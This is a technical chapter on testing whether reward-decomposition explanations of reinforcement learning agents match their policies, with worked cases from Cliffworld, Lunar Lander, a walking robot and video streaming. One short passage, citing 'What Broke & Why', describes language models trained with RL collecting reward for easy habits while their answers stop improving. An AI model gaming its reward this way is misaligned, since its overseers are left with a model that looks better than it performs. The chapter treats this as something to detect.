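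## Testing whether the explanation matches the policy

RDXs and MSXs use simple arithmetic on the component values, so they can only be as accurate as those values. Researchers call an explanation *faithful*, or say it has *fidelity*, when it matches the system it describes. A table of component values can match an agent in one way and not in another. For example, the racing car's values give swerving an advantage of 3.5 on the crash component. That advantage may be the reason the car swerved even if it poorly predicts how often the car crashes.

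### Three questions about fidelity

The word "faithful" covers at least three questions about such a table:

- Do the component values add up to the score that selected the action?
- Does each value equal the reward of that kind that the deployed policy will collect?
- Would removing the component change the choice?

Suppose swerving reduces the racing car's expected crash penalty by 3.0, not by the 3.5 the agent forecast. The table still adds up to the preference of 0.2 that made the car swerve, and removing the crash column would still change the choice, because progress and fuel both favour holding straight. But the crash forecast is wrong, and holding straight would have earned 0.3 more on average.

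HRA always passes the test of whether the component values add up to the overall value, because the agent chooses its actions by their sum. Its forecasts can still be wrong. In the gold and treasure task, the HRA agent's values for waiting correctly add up to 8.1, but it waits forever and collects nothing.

"Faithful" is similarly ambiguous when applied to other kinds of explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that pick out the parts of an input that mattered most to a model. One common criterion is whether the model stays confident when given only the selected words. Another is whether its confidence drops when the evaluator deletes those words. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either is enough for a model to classify it as negative. An explanation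 that selects only "dreadful" does well on the first criterion but badly on the second, because "awful" remains after the deletion. Shanklin and colleagues show that such criteria can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite order. They argue that "faithful" has no complete meaning until someone states what the explanation claims, which comparisons would test the claim, and how to combine the results.

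Many fidelity scores in reinforcement learning test how closely a substitute policy matches the original, but component values are not a substitute policy. *ReShap* (2026) explains an agent through a second, more interpretable policy, and defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the two policies choose the same action. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) extracts rules from written explanations of a policy and scores them for fidelity and performance. Agreement on actions is a sensible test of a substitute policy. But HRA would score 100 per cent on it, because an agent that acts on the sum of its component values always chooses the action those values favour.

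### The Cliffworld experiment

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves in Cliffworld, which is small enough for a program to calculate the correct forecasts. The agent moves one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into the edge of the grid has no effect. Gold is worth 10 points, a cliff −10, and the two treasures 1 and 15. Reaching a cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best route goes around and along a range of cliffs to the larger treasure.

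At successive points in training, the researchers took the agent's current greedy policy π and used the known rules of the grid to solve this equation for every component:

```
Q_c^π(s,a) = E[ R_c(s,a) + γ Q_c^π(s′, π(s′)) ]
```

They then averaged the absolute differences between these exact values and the learned ones. The test doesn't penalise a bad policy, so an agent that walks off a cliff can still have zero error if it predicts the fall correctly.

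The drDQN and deep drSARSA agents learned the best route, and their average error fell to nearly zero. The HRA agent failed to learn the route, and its error remained large. Results were similar in a version of the grid where moves sometimes didn't go as intended. The paper gives the monster's penalty as −20 in the text and −2 in a caption. This doesn't affect the comparison, since the exact and learned values come from the same environment, but anyone repeating the experiment would first need to determine which penalty is correct.

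The near-zero errors are good evidence that the update rules behave as the theory predicts, but weak evidence about large networks. Each network had no hidden layers and received only the agent's position, with a separate input for every cell. It therefore had its own weight for each cell and action, much like a table, and drQ's convergence proof covers tables.

The average error over the whole grid can also be close to zero even when the forecast is wrong in particular places. The drSARSA agent kept exploring at a rate of 0.1, so at each step beside a cliff it had a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off at random, which lowered its expected score by 0.25 points. The greedy agent never steps off, so along the cliff range the cliff forecast should be too pessimistic by up to 0.25 points for each remaining step.

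The researchers examined one cell directly below a treasure. The correct move is up, but the HRA agent moves right into the wall and stays in the cell until the episode runs out. It does this because its value for every move includes the treasure, but its values for the three moves that don't end the episode also include gold from among the cliffs. Assuming that this is the treasure worth 15, delaying it by one step at the discount factor of 0.99 reduces its value by only 0.15. A bar of gold 400 steps away would be worth more than that.

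The HRA agent never collects this gold or the treasure, so its correct treasure value for moving right is 0. HRA instead gives a value close to drDQN's, which is correct for drDQN because that agent would go up on the next step. Checking only the suspicious gold column would therefore miss the error in the treasure value.

### Harm that only exploration causes

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports wrong forecasts from an agent that played well. The agent played a strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of the map at every decision, and it lost points for harming friendly units. The researchers trained it with drSARSA for 30,000 games, while the rate of random actions fell from 0.9 to 0.1. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Yet its values for damage to friendly units were strongly negative,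 even for many attacks on enemies. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to drSARSA, which had included in those values the harm the agent did while exploring.

To estimate the effect roughly, suppose two of the four quadrants always hold friendly units. An agent that acts at random a tenth of the time will attack one by accident on 5 per cent of its turns. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, all later turns in a long game together count as much as nine immediate ones. Each forecast therefore includes about 0.45 accidental attacks on friendly units, although the deployed agent would make none.

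Only eight of the 124 people in the study pointed out the problem, and all eight had seen the component values. One of them suggested that the agent feared a map with four friendly forts. This guess is reasonable because even the deployed agent has to attack a friendly fort on such a map, so part of the negative forecast may be correct. The chart cannot separate that part from the part due to exploration.

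The paper calls its explanations "sound" because the researchers did not approximate or simplify them. The numbers on the screen were the ones the agent added up to choose its attacks, but that does not make them accurate forecasts. An RDX might have been more accurate than the charts participants saw, because subtraction removes any accidental harm that is the same for both actions. Harm that depends on the action would remain, for example if one attack keeps the agent alive longer and so gives it more turns to explore.

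### Running the policy to test a forecast

The most direct test is to let the agent carry on and count what it collects. With a simulator that can return to a saved state, the procedure has five steps:

1. Save the state in which the agent made the decision, and pick the two actions to compare.
2. Restore the state, force one of the actions, and let the deployed policy choose every later action. Switch exploration off if it will be off in use.
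3. Add up the discounted rewards for each component until the episode ends, starting with the reward for the forced action.
4. Repeat this many times with new random events, and calculate each component's mean and standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, and it measures how far the mean is likely to be from the true value.
5. Do the same for the other action. Compare the means with the forecasts, and the differences between the means with the RDX.

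Suppose the agent predicts a crash reward of −1.5 for swerving. In 400 runs, the crash reward has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error is 2/√400 = 0.1. The true value is probably between −0.4 and 0. The prediction is 13 standard errors from the mean, so chance cannot explain the gap. Four crashes in the 400 runs would produce these figures if each subtracted 20 points and happened almost immediately. A mean of −1.5 would require about 30 such crashes.

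The explanation could still be correct despite this error. Suppose the forecast for holding straight is −4.0. If the actual mean is −2.7, both forecasts are too low by 1.3, and the RDX entry of +2.5 is correct. If the actual mean is −4.0, the real advantage of swerving is 3.8, and the RDX entry is too low. Testing only the chosen action can't distinguish these cases.

Confirming a small preference takes many more runs. If the runs are independent and each action's mean total reward has a standard error of 0.1, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to confirm the racing car's overall preference of 0.2. If the total rewards for each action have a standard deviation of 2, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 takes 3,200 runs per action. Fewer runs are usually enough when a simulator can repeat the same random events for both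 actions, because luck that affects both cancels in the difference.

Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to test. Suppose a crash happens once in 1,000 runs and loses the agent 1,000 points, so its true value is −1. There is a 67 per cent chance that 400 runs will contain no crash. The mean and the standard error would then both be 0, and a correct forecast of −1 would look badly wrong. An event that never occurs in 400 runs could still have a probability as high as about 0.75 per cent, so the tester should use that limit instead of a standard error of zero.

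Long tasks add another source of error because the tester has to stop each run at some point. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, stopping after H steps can leave up to γ^H/(1−γ) out of the discounted total. At γ = 0.99, that is 36.6 after 100 steps but only 0.004 after 1,000. Making many comparisons also produces false failures. Testing nine components for four actions in 100 states takes 3,600 comparisons, so a test that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct forecasts would reject about 180 even if every forecast were correct. The tester can rerun the failures with new random events, and only the forecasts that are actually wrong should keep failing.

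A physical robot can't return to a saved state, so its designer may have to test the forecasts using only ordinary episodes. MacGlashan and colleagues found a bad landing forecast in Lunar Lander this way, by comparing component forecasts with the rewards that followed along an episode. But ordinary episodes mostly contain actions the policy prefers. Half of every RDX concerns an action the agent rejected, and the forecast for that action may be much less accurate.

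### Cheaper checks

The designer can find some errors without any new runs, starting by comparing the total shown in the chart with the score that the agent used. If the agent computes that score by adding up the component values, they must match it, but the program that draws the chart can still get them wrong. The comparison would reveal a mistake such as leaving out a weight, reading an old copy of the network, or omitting SAC-D's entropy component.

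The next check is whether each component's value has a possible sign and size. A component that contains only penalties can never have a positive value, yet Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values for penalties, such as the one for speed, in their HRA agent for Lunar Lander. An event that ends the episode can happen only once, which also limits its value. If Cliffworld's monster carries a 20-point penalty, its value must lie between −20 and 0. If the penalty is 2 points, a value of −5 is impossible.

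A designer can force the values to stay within these limits. MacGlashan and colleagues did so after noticing that crash forecasts drifted above zero once their agent had learned to land. They capped the training target for crashes at 0 and added a penalty for positive estimates. The forecasts became easier to interpret, and the agent learned just as well. But once training enforces the sign, a correct sign is no longer evidence that the forecast is accurate.

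A stronger check uses recorded steps. Under a fixed policy, a component's value for an action should on average equal the component's reward for that step plus its discounted value for the policy's next action. In the Cliffworld cell below the treasure, the HRA agent keeps moving right, which leaves it in the same cell and earns no gold. The gold value g of moving right must therefore satisfy g = 0.99g, so g = 0.

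A forecast can have a large error even when the discrepancies in this check are small. With γ = 0.99 and g = 9, the two sides differ by only 0.09. In general, the error can be as large as the biggest discrepancy divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times that discrepancy when γ = 0.99.

Repeated training runs show how much the forecasts depend on chance. If five agents give crash values between −0.3 and −4 for the same swerve, an explanation shouldn't rely on just one of them. The forecasts may be inaccurate, or the agents may have learned different policies, in which case all five values could be correct. To find out which, the designer can freeze one policy and retrain only its forecasts. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, since five HRA agents could all forecast the same gold and never collect it.

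These checks should all include states the agent rarely encounters. An agent that nearly always drives well has little experience of sliding towards a barrier, yet people are most likely to want an explanation after such an event. The designer can reach these states by forcing a few bad actions before the test begins. Errors in these states should be reported separately, because averaging them with errors from thousands of easy states would hide them.

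### Removing a component

To test whether a component changed a decision, a program can set that component's weight to zero and check which action then has the highest sum. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) effectively ran a large test of this kind on the card game Coup, where players may lie about their cards. The agent learned separate values for winning, successful lies, successful challenges and baiting opponents into bad challenges. During training, only winning had a weight above zero.

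The researchers recorded 5,000 games and worked out what the agent would have done in the same situations with a weight of 1, 0 or −1 on lying. The weight substantially changed how often it lied. They then had the agent play new games with weights from −5 to 5. At a weight of 1, up to 70 per cent of its actions were lies. With negative weights, lying fell almost to zero and the agent won nearly as often as before.

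The recorded situations give the cleaner answer about a single decision, because only the weight differs. In new games, each changed action leads to new situations, and the component values become less suitable because they forecast lies by a player who cares only about winning, while the agent with the new weight also chooses its later actions differently. A weight of zero removes the reward for lying, but the agent may still lie because lying helps it win.

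Removing an object from the world is a different test from removing a component from the sum. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by editing the state. A language model drafts an explanation of an agent's decision in Crafter, an open-world survival game, and splits it into claims. To test a claim that the agent made a pickaxe to gather iron, the program can remove the iron and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the program counts the claim as refuted.

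To score each finished explanation, another language model derives five predictions from it about what the agent would do in edited states, and the program runs the agent to see which come true. Over 41 scenarios, the best existing method scored 0.20, and the method that checked its claims scored 0.46. When the language model reflected on its draft without running the agent, its explanations scored only 0.18. They were highly fluent, so fluency was not a sign of accuracy. Kim and colleagues caution that 0.46 is not the share of statements that are true, because each explanation is tested on different predictions, and the tests may be easier when an explanation states a few simple behaviours than when it describes a broader policy.

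Removing the gold component from the sum would make the HRA agent in Cliffworld go up to the treasure, so the gold component explains why the agent stays at the wall. But the agent would act the same if the gold were removed from the map, because the network's only input is the agent's position. A program that tested this explanation by editing the state would therefore reject it, even though it is correct. The result would still show that the agent cannot detect whether the gold is there.

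Tests like these remain uncommon. Saulières counted 238 papers directly within explainable reinforcement learning and found that only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method in the field. The recent tests mostly check whether an explanation predicts actions, so a designer who wants to know whether the values in the crash column are right still has to measure crashes.

### When a wrong forecast explains the choice

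In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) credit reward decomposition with "faithfully representing the underlying decision model". They contrast it with saliency maps, which are generated after training and may not reflect what the agent learned. Their agents used HRA, which updates each component separately. They checked that HRA learned about as well as an undivided agent in their driving task, but this comparison doesn't show whether the component forecasts are accurate.

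One of their agents shows what can go wrong. This car earns 8 points for being in the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes. It also earns 1 for speeding up, which the following calculation leaves out. Suppose the road is empty and endless and the discount factor is 0.9. HRA's forecast for the right-hand lane assumes that the car will stay there, and its forecast for lane changes assumes that the car will change lanes at every step. For a car already in the right-hand lane, the values are:

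| | Right-hand lane | Lane changes | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay: HRA forecast | 80 | 27 | 107 |
| Stay: reward collected | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Move left: HRA forecast | 72 | 30 | 102 |
| Move left: reward collected | 72 | 5.7 | 77.7 |

The agent stays in its lane, which is the best choice, but its forecasts still include 27 points for lane changes it will never make. According to HRA, staying gives up 3 points of lane-change reward. The real figure is 5.7, because a car that moved left would earn the reward again when it moved back. The real preference for staying is therefore 2.3 points, less than half the 5 that HRA shows.

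Septon and colleagues' claim is therefore correct about the score that selects the action, but wrong if it refers to the rewards that will follow. Their participants had to judge which rewards mattered most to each agent. HRA values can help with that because a reward with a larger weight tends to have a larger value. However, the same charts would be a poor guide to how often the car will change lanes.

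Someone could defend HRA by arguing that a wrong forecast still explains a choice if it caused the choice. If a man takes an umbrella because he expects rain, his expectation explains why he took it even if the day stays dry. Similarly, the gold forecast explains why the Cliffworld agent moves into the wall. Without that forecast the agent would act differently, and reporting the correct value of 0 instead would hide the cause.

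This reply is right about causes, and it matters most to a developer trying to repair the agent. But it doesn't justify telling a passenger that the car expects to change lanes, because HRA's number is an accurate forecast for a different car, one rewarded only for changing lanes.

MacGlashan and colleagues warn that value estimates represent an agent's beliefs and not the truth. A chart could therefore show two numbers for each component: the estimate used in the decision and the average reward from test runs. The developer could use the estimate to see what caused the action, while the passenger could use the average to see what is likely to follow. If the two numbers were far apart, both readers would know that the estimate may be wrong.

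### Fitting component values after training

Many agents learn only a single value for each action. A designer can still fit component values to such an agent by freezing its policy π and training on recorded steps, with the reward for each step split into its parts:

```
Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′)) ]
```

The recorded action a can come from any policy that explores enough, so the forecasts can cover actions that π does not choose. The next action always comes from π, so the values describe the deployed policy rather than the policy that gathered the data.

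Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, used a version of this approach on a simulated taxi that can get stuck in traffic and run out of fuel. They trained the taxi with ordinary Q-learning, then fitted forecasts of the probability of each of six events at each future step. Because every event has a fixed reward, such as 20 points for dropping off the passenger or −100 for running out of fuel, multiplying each event's probability by its reward gives the expected reward from that event. They prove that the forecasts converge if they are stored in a table and the data keep covering every action in every state.

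They also calculated the exact probabilities from the rules of the simulator and compared them with the forecasts in states from 10,000 episodes. In this table, the typical error is the square root of their mean squared error:

| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Typical error, rejected actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
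| Failure | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Move | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are accurate for all actions. The typical errors support this, but the largest ones do not, especially for rejected actions. If the forecast probability of running out of fuel at some step is wrong by 0.34, the expected reward at that step is wrong by 34 points, more than the taxi earns for a whole successful trip. The average errors are probably small because most events are very unlikely at most steps, so a forecast near zero is usually close.

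Even perfectly fitted values describe what the policy leads to, not how the agent chose its action. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that it is impossible to recover the futures behind a Q-value from a trained Q-function alone. For example, two driving agents can have the same Q-values for opposite reasons. The fitted values must therefore come from new information about the environment, and they may differ from the agent's own estimates.

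Suppose the original network gives 5.0 for swerving and 4.8 for holding straight, while accurate fitted values add up to 4.1 and 4.6. The fitted table shows that swerving was a mistake and which rewards it sacrificed, but not why the network rated swerving higher. Checking whether the components add up to the network's values is therefore a real test for fitted values, although an agent that acts on its components passes it automatically. Removing the crash column from the fitted table would only show what a different agent, one that acted on the table, would do without it, because the original agent never used that column.

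To capture the agent's own estimates, the designer has to learn the components during training. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* does this for expected future states, with an algorithm that runs alongside ordinary learning and doesn't change what the agent learns. The same approach works for reward components stored in a table. If their values initially sum to the main Q-value and are updated with the same steps, learning rates and next actions, they will keep summing to it throughout training. Because they then include the Q-value's errors, they show why the agent swerved better than values fitted after training do, although the fitted values are a better guide to what will happen when it swerves.

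## Finding faults in agents and reward functions

Even a wrong forecast of a reward component can help a developer repair an agent, but it doesn't identify the fault by itself, because the cause may lie in the reward function, the update rule, the network's inputs or the agent's experience. Juozapaitis et al. and MacGlashan et al. published the most detailed cases, all in Cliffworld, Lunar Lander or a walking simulator.

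### Shaping outweighs the goal

Juozapaitis and colleagues looked at a moment when their drDQN agent was close to the landing pad and preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. The MSX consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the pad, although they had expected crash avoidance to be the main reason. Shaping rewards also dominated most other decisions by this agent and by one trained with deep drSARSA.

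MacGlashan and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in their influence plots for SAC-D, averaged over ten training runs. The crash penalty was influential early in training but less so later, while the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed stayed influential throughout. They call this "possible overreliance on shaping rewards". The two results come from different algorithms but the same simulator, which suggests that the simulator's reward function is the cause.

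This isn't clearly a fault, since both kinds of agent learned to land and shaping is meant to guide them. Exact potential-based shaping would not have affected any comparison, so large shaping entries mean that the shaping is inexact or the forecasts are wrong, but the agent may still land well.

The crash entry may also be small without indicating a fault, because an RDX changes only the first action. If the rocket does nothing for one step, a good policy can usually correct the mistake on the next. If the delay raises the chance of a crash by only one percentage point, a 100-point penalty contributes about 1 point to the comparison. Holding the rejected action for more steps, as *TalkToAgent* allows in simulation, would show whether crash avoidance matters over a longer period.

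A more direct test is to leave out the shaping columns and add up the rest. Here are invented differences for two states in which the agent fires the main engine:

| Main engine minus doing nothing | Speed shaping | Distance shaping | Crash | Fuel | Sum without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | +5 | +2 | +2.0 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| State B | +5 | +2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

In both states, the MSX is that speed shaping outweighs fuel. In state A, firing the engine is also the better action for the real goal, so the shaping does no harm. In state B, the shaping makes the agent waste fuel. If the component values are accurate, the standard policy improvement result, applied to the unshaped reward, guarantees that a policy that always took the action with the highest unshaped sum would earn at least as much real reward as the current one. A designer can check how often the shaped and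 unshaped sums lead to different actions, and by how much they differ, before deciding whether to change anything.

If they often disagree, the next step is to correct the shaping by discounting the new state's score and setting the final score to zero. Training several agents with each version and comparing their landing rates and fuel use would confirm the diagnosis. Neither team reports doing this.

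MacGlashan and colleagues also noticed that several components never had much influence, and suggested that these might be unnecessary or need more attention. Removing a component on this evidence alone would be risky. For example, once an agent flies safely, small changes to its actions hardly affect the predicted crash penalty, so the penalty has little influence. But an agent retrained without it might crash.

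### The agent prefers to fail

The HRA agent in Lunar Lander never learned to land. It flew out of the frame or toppled over and fell. Just before one crash, its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the agent was ending episodes quickly to escape these penalties.

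A developer who saw only this chart might reduce the fuel penalty. That could be the right repair for a different agent, one that had no way to land. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 point per step adds up to 100 points over an endless flight. Any larger fuel penalty would make hovering forever worse than an immediate crash with a 100-point penalty, so that agent would be right to crash.

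The drDQN agent learned to land with the same rewards, so the fault in this case was in HRA's update rule rather than the reward function. The rule forecasts each reward component as if all later actions were chosen to maximize that component alone. The crash forecast therefore assumes that the agent will do everything possible to avoid crashing after the current step, while the fuel forecast assumes that it will never fire an engine again. As a result, doing nothing seems to save fuel with almost no risk of crashing until it is too late to recover.

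When an agent prefers to fail, a good general test is to train a second agent with drQ on the same reward. If the second agent behaves well, the developer should replace the original agent's update rule. If it also prefers to fail, the developer should next check the balance of the penalties and whether the agent has ever experienced success.

### A penalty has a positive forecast

The same HRA agent forecast huge positive values for penalties, such as the one for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to Adam, a common training method that adapts the size of each parameter's updates. Early in training, Adam can push some estimates slightly above zero. The targets for earlier steps then include these estimates, and the error grows. HRA's rule probably made this worse, because its target for each component uses the next action with the highest estimate for that component.

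This discovery casts doubt on the explanation of why the agent crashed. Suppose the speed forecast is +520 for doing nothing and +500 for firing the engine. The RDX shows an advantage of 20 for doing nothing, which looks like a smaller penalty, but both forecasts are rewards the rocket cannot earn. Subtraction hides the error, so a developer should check the component values before interpreting their differences.

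The sign check also depends on the reward code. In the standard Gym version of Lunar Lander, the speed shaping is the change in a score, so a rocket that slows down receives a positive reward. A positive forecast might therefore be correct, unless it exceeds 100 times the rocket's current speed in the simulator's units.

MacGlashan and colleagues limited their sign constraints to components with a definite sign: the crash penalty, the two fuel costs and the landing bonus. For crashes, the cap on the target and the penalty for positive estimates were

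```
target:       y = min( 0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s′,a′) )
extra loss:   ½ Q_crash(s,a)  if Q_crash(s,a) > 0,  otherwise 0
```

They also used Adam, but their errors appeared after the agent had learned to land, not at the start of training. The errors were worst when they cut the replay memory from 1,000,000 steps to 20,000, the setting they used for the demonstration. This is probably because an agent that lands reliably soon fills a small memory with safe flights and has no recent crashes to learn from. If so, the constraint addresses the errors but not the lack of crash data that causes them.

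The developer should therefore find out when the errors begin. If they begin early, the developer can repeat the run with a lower learning rate or a different optimiser. If they begin after the agent improves, the developer can count the crashes left in the memory and keep some of the older ones. In either case, comparing the forecasts with actual crash rewards from test runs would show whether the forecasts have become accurate rather than just negative.

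### A forecast stays flat as the reward approaches

MacGlashan and colleagues found another fault by plotting SAC-D's component forecasts against the discounted rewards that followed. Near the end of a successful flight, every forecast was flat. This was correct for most components, but the landing forecast should have been rising as the bonus approached.

The simulator awards the landing bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change during that time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 100 is worth about 78 points 25 steps before it arrives and 99 points one step before. The network must give the same forecast at both moments because the observations are identical, so more training would not have helped.

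The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the rocket came to rest. To test it, they recorded 2,000 flights from an agent trained without this input and used them to train two new landing forecasts, one with the input and one without. They then compared the forecasts on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings:

| Inputs | Typical error (RMSE) | Correlation with actual return |
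|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With time at rest | 1.05 | 0.996 |

The best constant guess over 25 steps of waiting would have a typical error of about 6.4, so the original forecast was only slightly better than a constant. This repair is the most convincing in the two papers because both forecasts used the same policy and data. But it fixed the forecast rather than the agent's behaviour. The rocket had already landed, and no action was likely to change the result.

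The same method could find more serious problems. A developer who sees a flat forecast can search the records for steps with identical observations but consistently different later rewards. If there are many, the agent needs another input or a memory of earlier observations. If there are none, the network may need more training or capacity.

### The agent stands still

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross ground with pits and other obstacles. It earns reward for moving forward and loses reward for falling. A robot that moves at random is much more likely to fall than to make progress, so it can learn to stand still before it learns to walk.

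MacGlashan and colleagues examined the component values during a robot's training. Early on, the forecast for forward progress was close to zero, and the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for progress. As the robot improved, progress became more influential than the penalty. This suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration.

They therefore started training with a penalty weight of 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten trials, the robot made significantly more forward progress on average in evaluations during the first 200,000 training updates than it did with a constant weight of 1. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a plot.

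Forward progress is the right evidence here because the influence plots would have changed anyway. A component's influence is proportional to its weight, so setting the penalty's weight to 0.01 immediately reduces its influence a hundredfold, even if the robot behaves exactly as before. But progress doesn't show whether the robot fell more often, so a full comparison would also include falls and the total reward with the original weights. MacGlashan and colleagues note that SAC-D eventually learned good policies in this environment without the schedule, so the schedule's benefit was faster learning.

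Anyone who wants to reuse the schedule should be careful with the published formula:

```
w(t) = tanh( 0.0004 · x ),   where x = t − 100 if t ≥ 100, and x = 0.01 otherwise
```

The paper defines t as the number of training updates. With that definition, the weight would start at 0.000004 instead of 0.01 and reach 0.96 after 5,100 updates, although the paper describes it as approaching 1 after a million. If t counted hundreds of updates, the final weight would be about right, but the starting weight would still be too low.

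*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses a similar schedule without this kind of diagnosis. It divides a robot's rewards into those that help it learn the task and those that specify how it should behave, such as rewards for efficiency. It trains on the task first because a heavy efficiency penalty can stop the robot from exploring enough to learn the task. A designer could therefore try a schedule whenever a robot stands still, but influence plots can help the designer decide which penalty to reduce.

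Reward decomposition explanations can also help later in training. During one run over the obstacles, progress had the most influence until the trained robot was about to fall into a pit. Progress dominated again after the robot recovered, but then the robot got stuck and the falling penalty had the most influence. MacGlashan and colleagues interpret this as a preference for standing over falling, and suggest more exploration if the obstacle is passable. Starting some training episodes just in front of the obstacle would test that suggestion.

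### One component drives too many decisions

Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, applied component values to video streaming, where an agent chooses the quality of each few-second piece of video. Its reward increases with picture quality and decreases when the quality changes or the video stalls. The researchers considered an operator who wants to know why the agent lowers the quality even when the connection seems good.

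They left the agent's learning process unchanged and trained a separate network to forecast each reward component. To get training data, they replayed recorded network conditions and measured the rewards that followed the agent's actions. Some replays began with an exploratory action, so the forecasts also covered choices the agent would normally reject. On new recordings, the forecasts were more accurate than those from two methods that sampled possible futures.

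For each unexpected drop in quality, the researchers compared the agent's choice with keeping the quality steady and recorded the reward component with the largest absolute difference. When the stalling penalty had a weight of 100, it usually had the largest difference. At weights of 25 and 10, there were fewer drops and stalling was less often the main factor. The researchers took this as a sign that the original weight was too high.

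Their rule picks the component with the largest difference, which can be the wrong one because that difference may count against the choice. Suppose lowering the quality now loses 5 points of picture quality but saves 3 points by avoiding a sharper change later and 3 by preventing a stall. The rule picks picture quality, the only component that favoured keeping the quality steady. An MSX would correctly list the other two as the reasons for the drop.

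The lower weights also don't prove that viewers were better off. Reducing the weight from 100 to 10 makes the same expected stall count a tenth as much, so stalling would be the largest difference less often even if nothing else changed. Fewer drops in quality might also come with more frozen videos. To confirm the repair, an operator would need to compare the number of stalls and quality drops, and the average picture quality, at each weight.

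Patel and colleagues also used the forecasts to warn of problems, raising an alert when a component's forecast crossed a threshold. The alerts caught most long stalls with few false alarms, while the sampling methods missed all of these stalls. The sampling methods were better at detecting large drops in quality but raised more false alarms. Each forecast took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for sampling.

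### Would a log of rewards be enough?

A developer can find faults by logging the reward from each component, without training any extra forecasts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a reward that summed points for correct answers and points for good habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. The habits were often easier to learn, so a model could collect those points while its answers failed to improve. A developer can detect this just by plotting each kind of reward over time.

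Developers also use logs to redesign rewards. *REvolve* (2024) gives a language model the minimum, average and maximum of each reward component during training, along with people's comments on how the agent drives. The language model then combines parts of successful reward functions into a new one.

Logs would also have revealed some of the faults described above. The walking robot's lack of progress would have been visible in the logs or to anyone watching it. Comparing an ordinary agent's single forecast with the total reward at the end of a flight would also have revealed the flat landing forecast. Learning the components separately mainly made it easier to tell which reward was involved.

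But logs of the rewards an agent received don't show why it chose its actions. A car that brakes for every obstacle never incurs a crash penalty, so its log shows zero for crashes, as does the log of a car on an empty road. Yet the crash penalty may have determined every turn the first car made. Similarly, a streaming log might show many drops in quality and no stalls. It can't show whether the drops prevented stalls or were unnecessary, because that depends on what would have happened without them.

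With a simulator, test runs of both actions can show that shaping dominates an agent's decisions, without learned component values. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore claim too much when they state that, as far as they know, their approach is the only way to observe this. The learned values are still necessary for finding out what the agent expected, as with the impossible speed forecasts. They are also quicker to obtain than test runs for thousands of decisions, or when no simulator is available.

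### Faults in recent applications

Recent papers more often describe using reward components to train or check agents than to repair faults. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines the components with flight paths and saliency maps to examine how an agent's priorities change and whether it follows safety constraints. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a driving agent with a critic whose eight components add up exactly to the original reward.

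Six of DriveZero's components would be hard to use for diagnosis. They come from a single reward that multiplies six scores for driving quality, so a poor score on one reduces the whole reward. A fixed rule then divides this reward among the six components, so a fall in one component may come from a failure on another score. The reward also omits traffic-light violations, which the researchers measure separately, so a critic trained on it cannot forecast a penalty for running a red light.

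In process control, comparing an agent's behaviour with an alternative can show that an apparent fault is harmless. The water-tank agent in *TalkToAgent* sometimes let a tank's level move away from its target before correcting it. In simulation, the opposite behaviour removed this initial error in the first tank but made the same problem worse in the second, and overall control deteriorated. The pumps affect both tanks, so the agent had allowed a small error in one to avoid a larger one in the other.

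In all these cases, researchers were demonstrating their own methods, often on simulators whose flaws were easy to look up. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that their approach takes less computation than trial and error, but they did not compare the two. None of these studies compared how quickly developers repaired an agent when given component values and when given only the usual logs.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a test of this kind, called EvalXRL, but have not yet reported results. They plan to give a language model a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, such as reward decomposition, and ask it to repair the agent. The score is

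```
(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance of a sound agent − performance when broken)
```

limited to between 0 and 1. They will subtract the score that the same language model achieves without an explanation method. If a broken agent earns 20 points, a sound one 100, and the repaired agent 80 with component values but 68 without them, the scores are 0.75 and 0.60, and the method gets credit for 0.15. The language model can read the agent's code in both cases, so component values will have to reveal something that the code does not make obvious.

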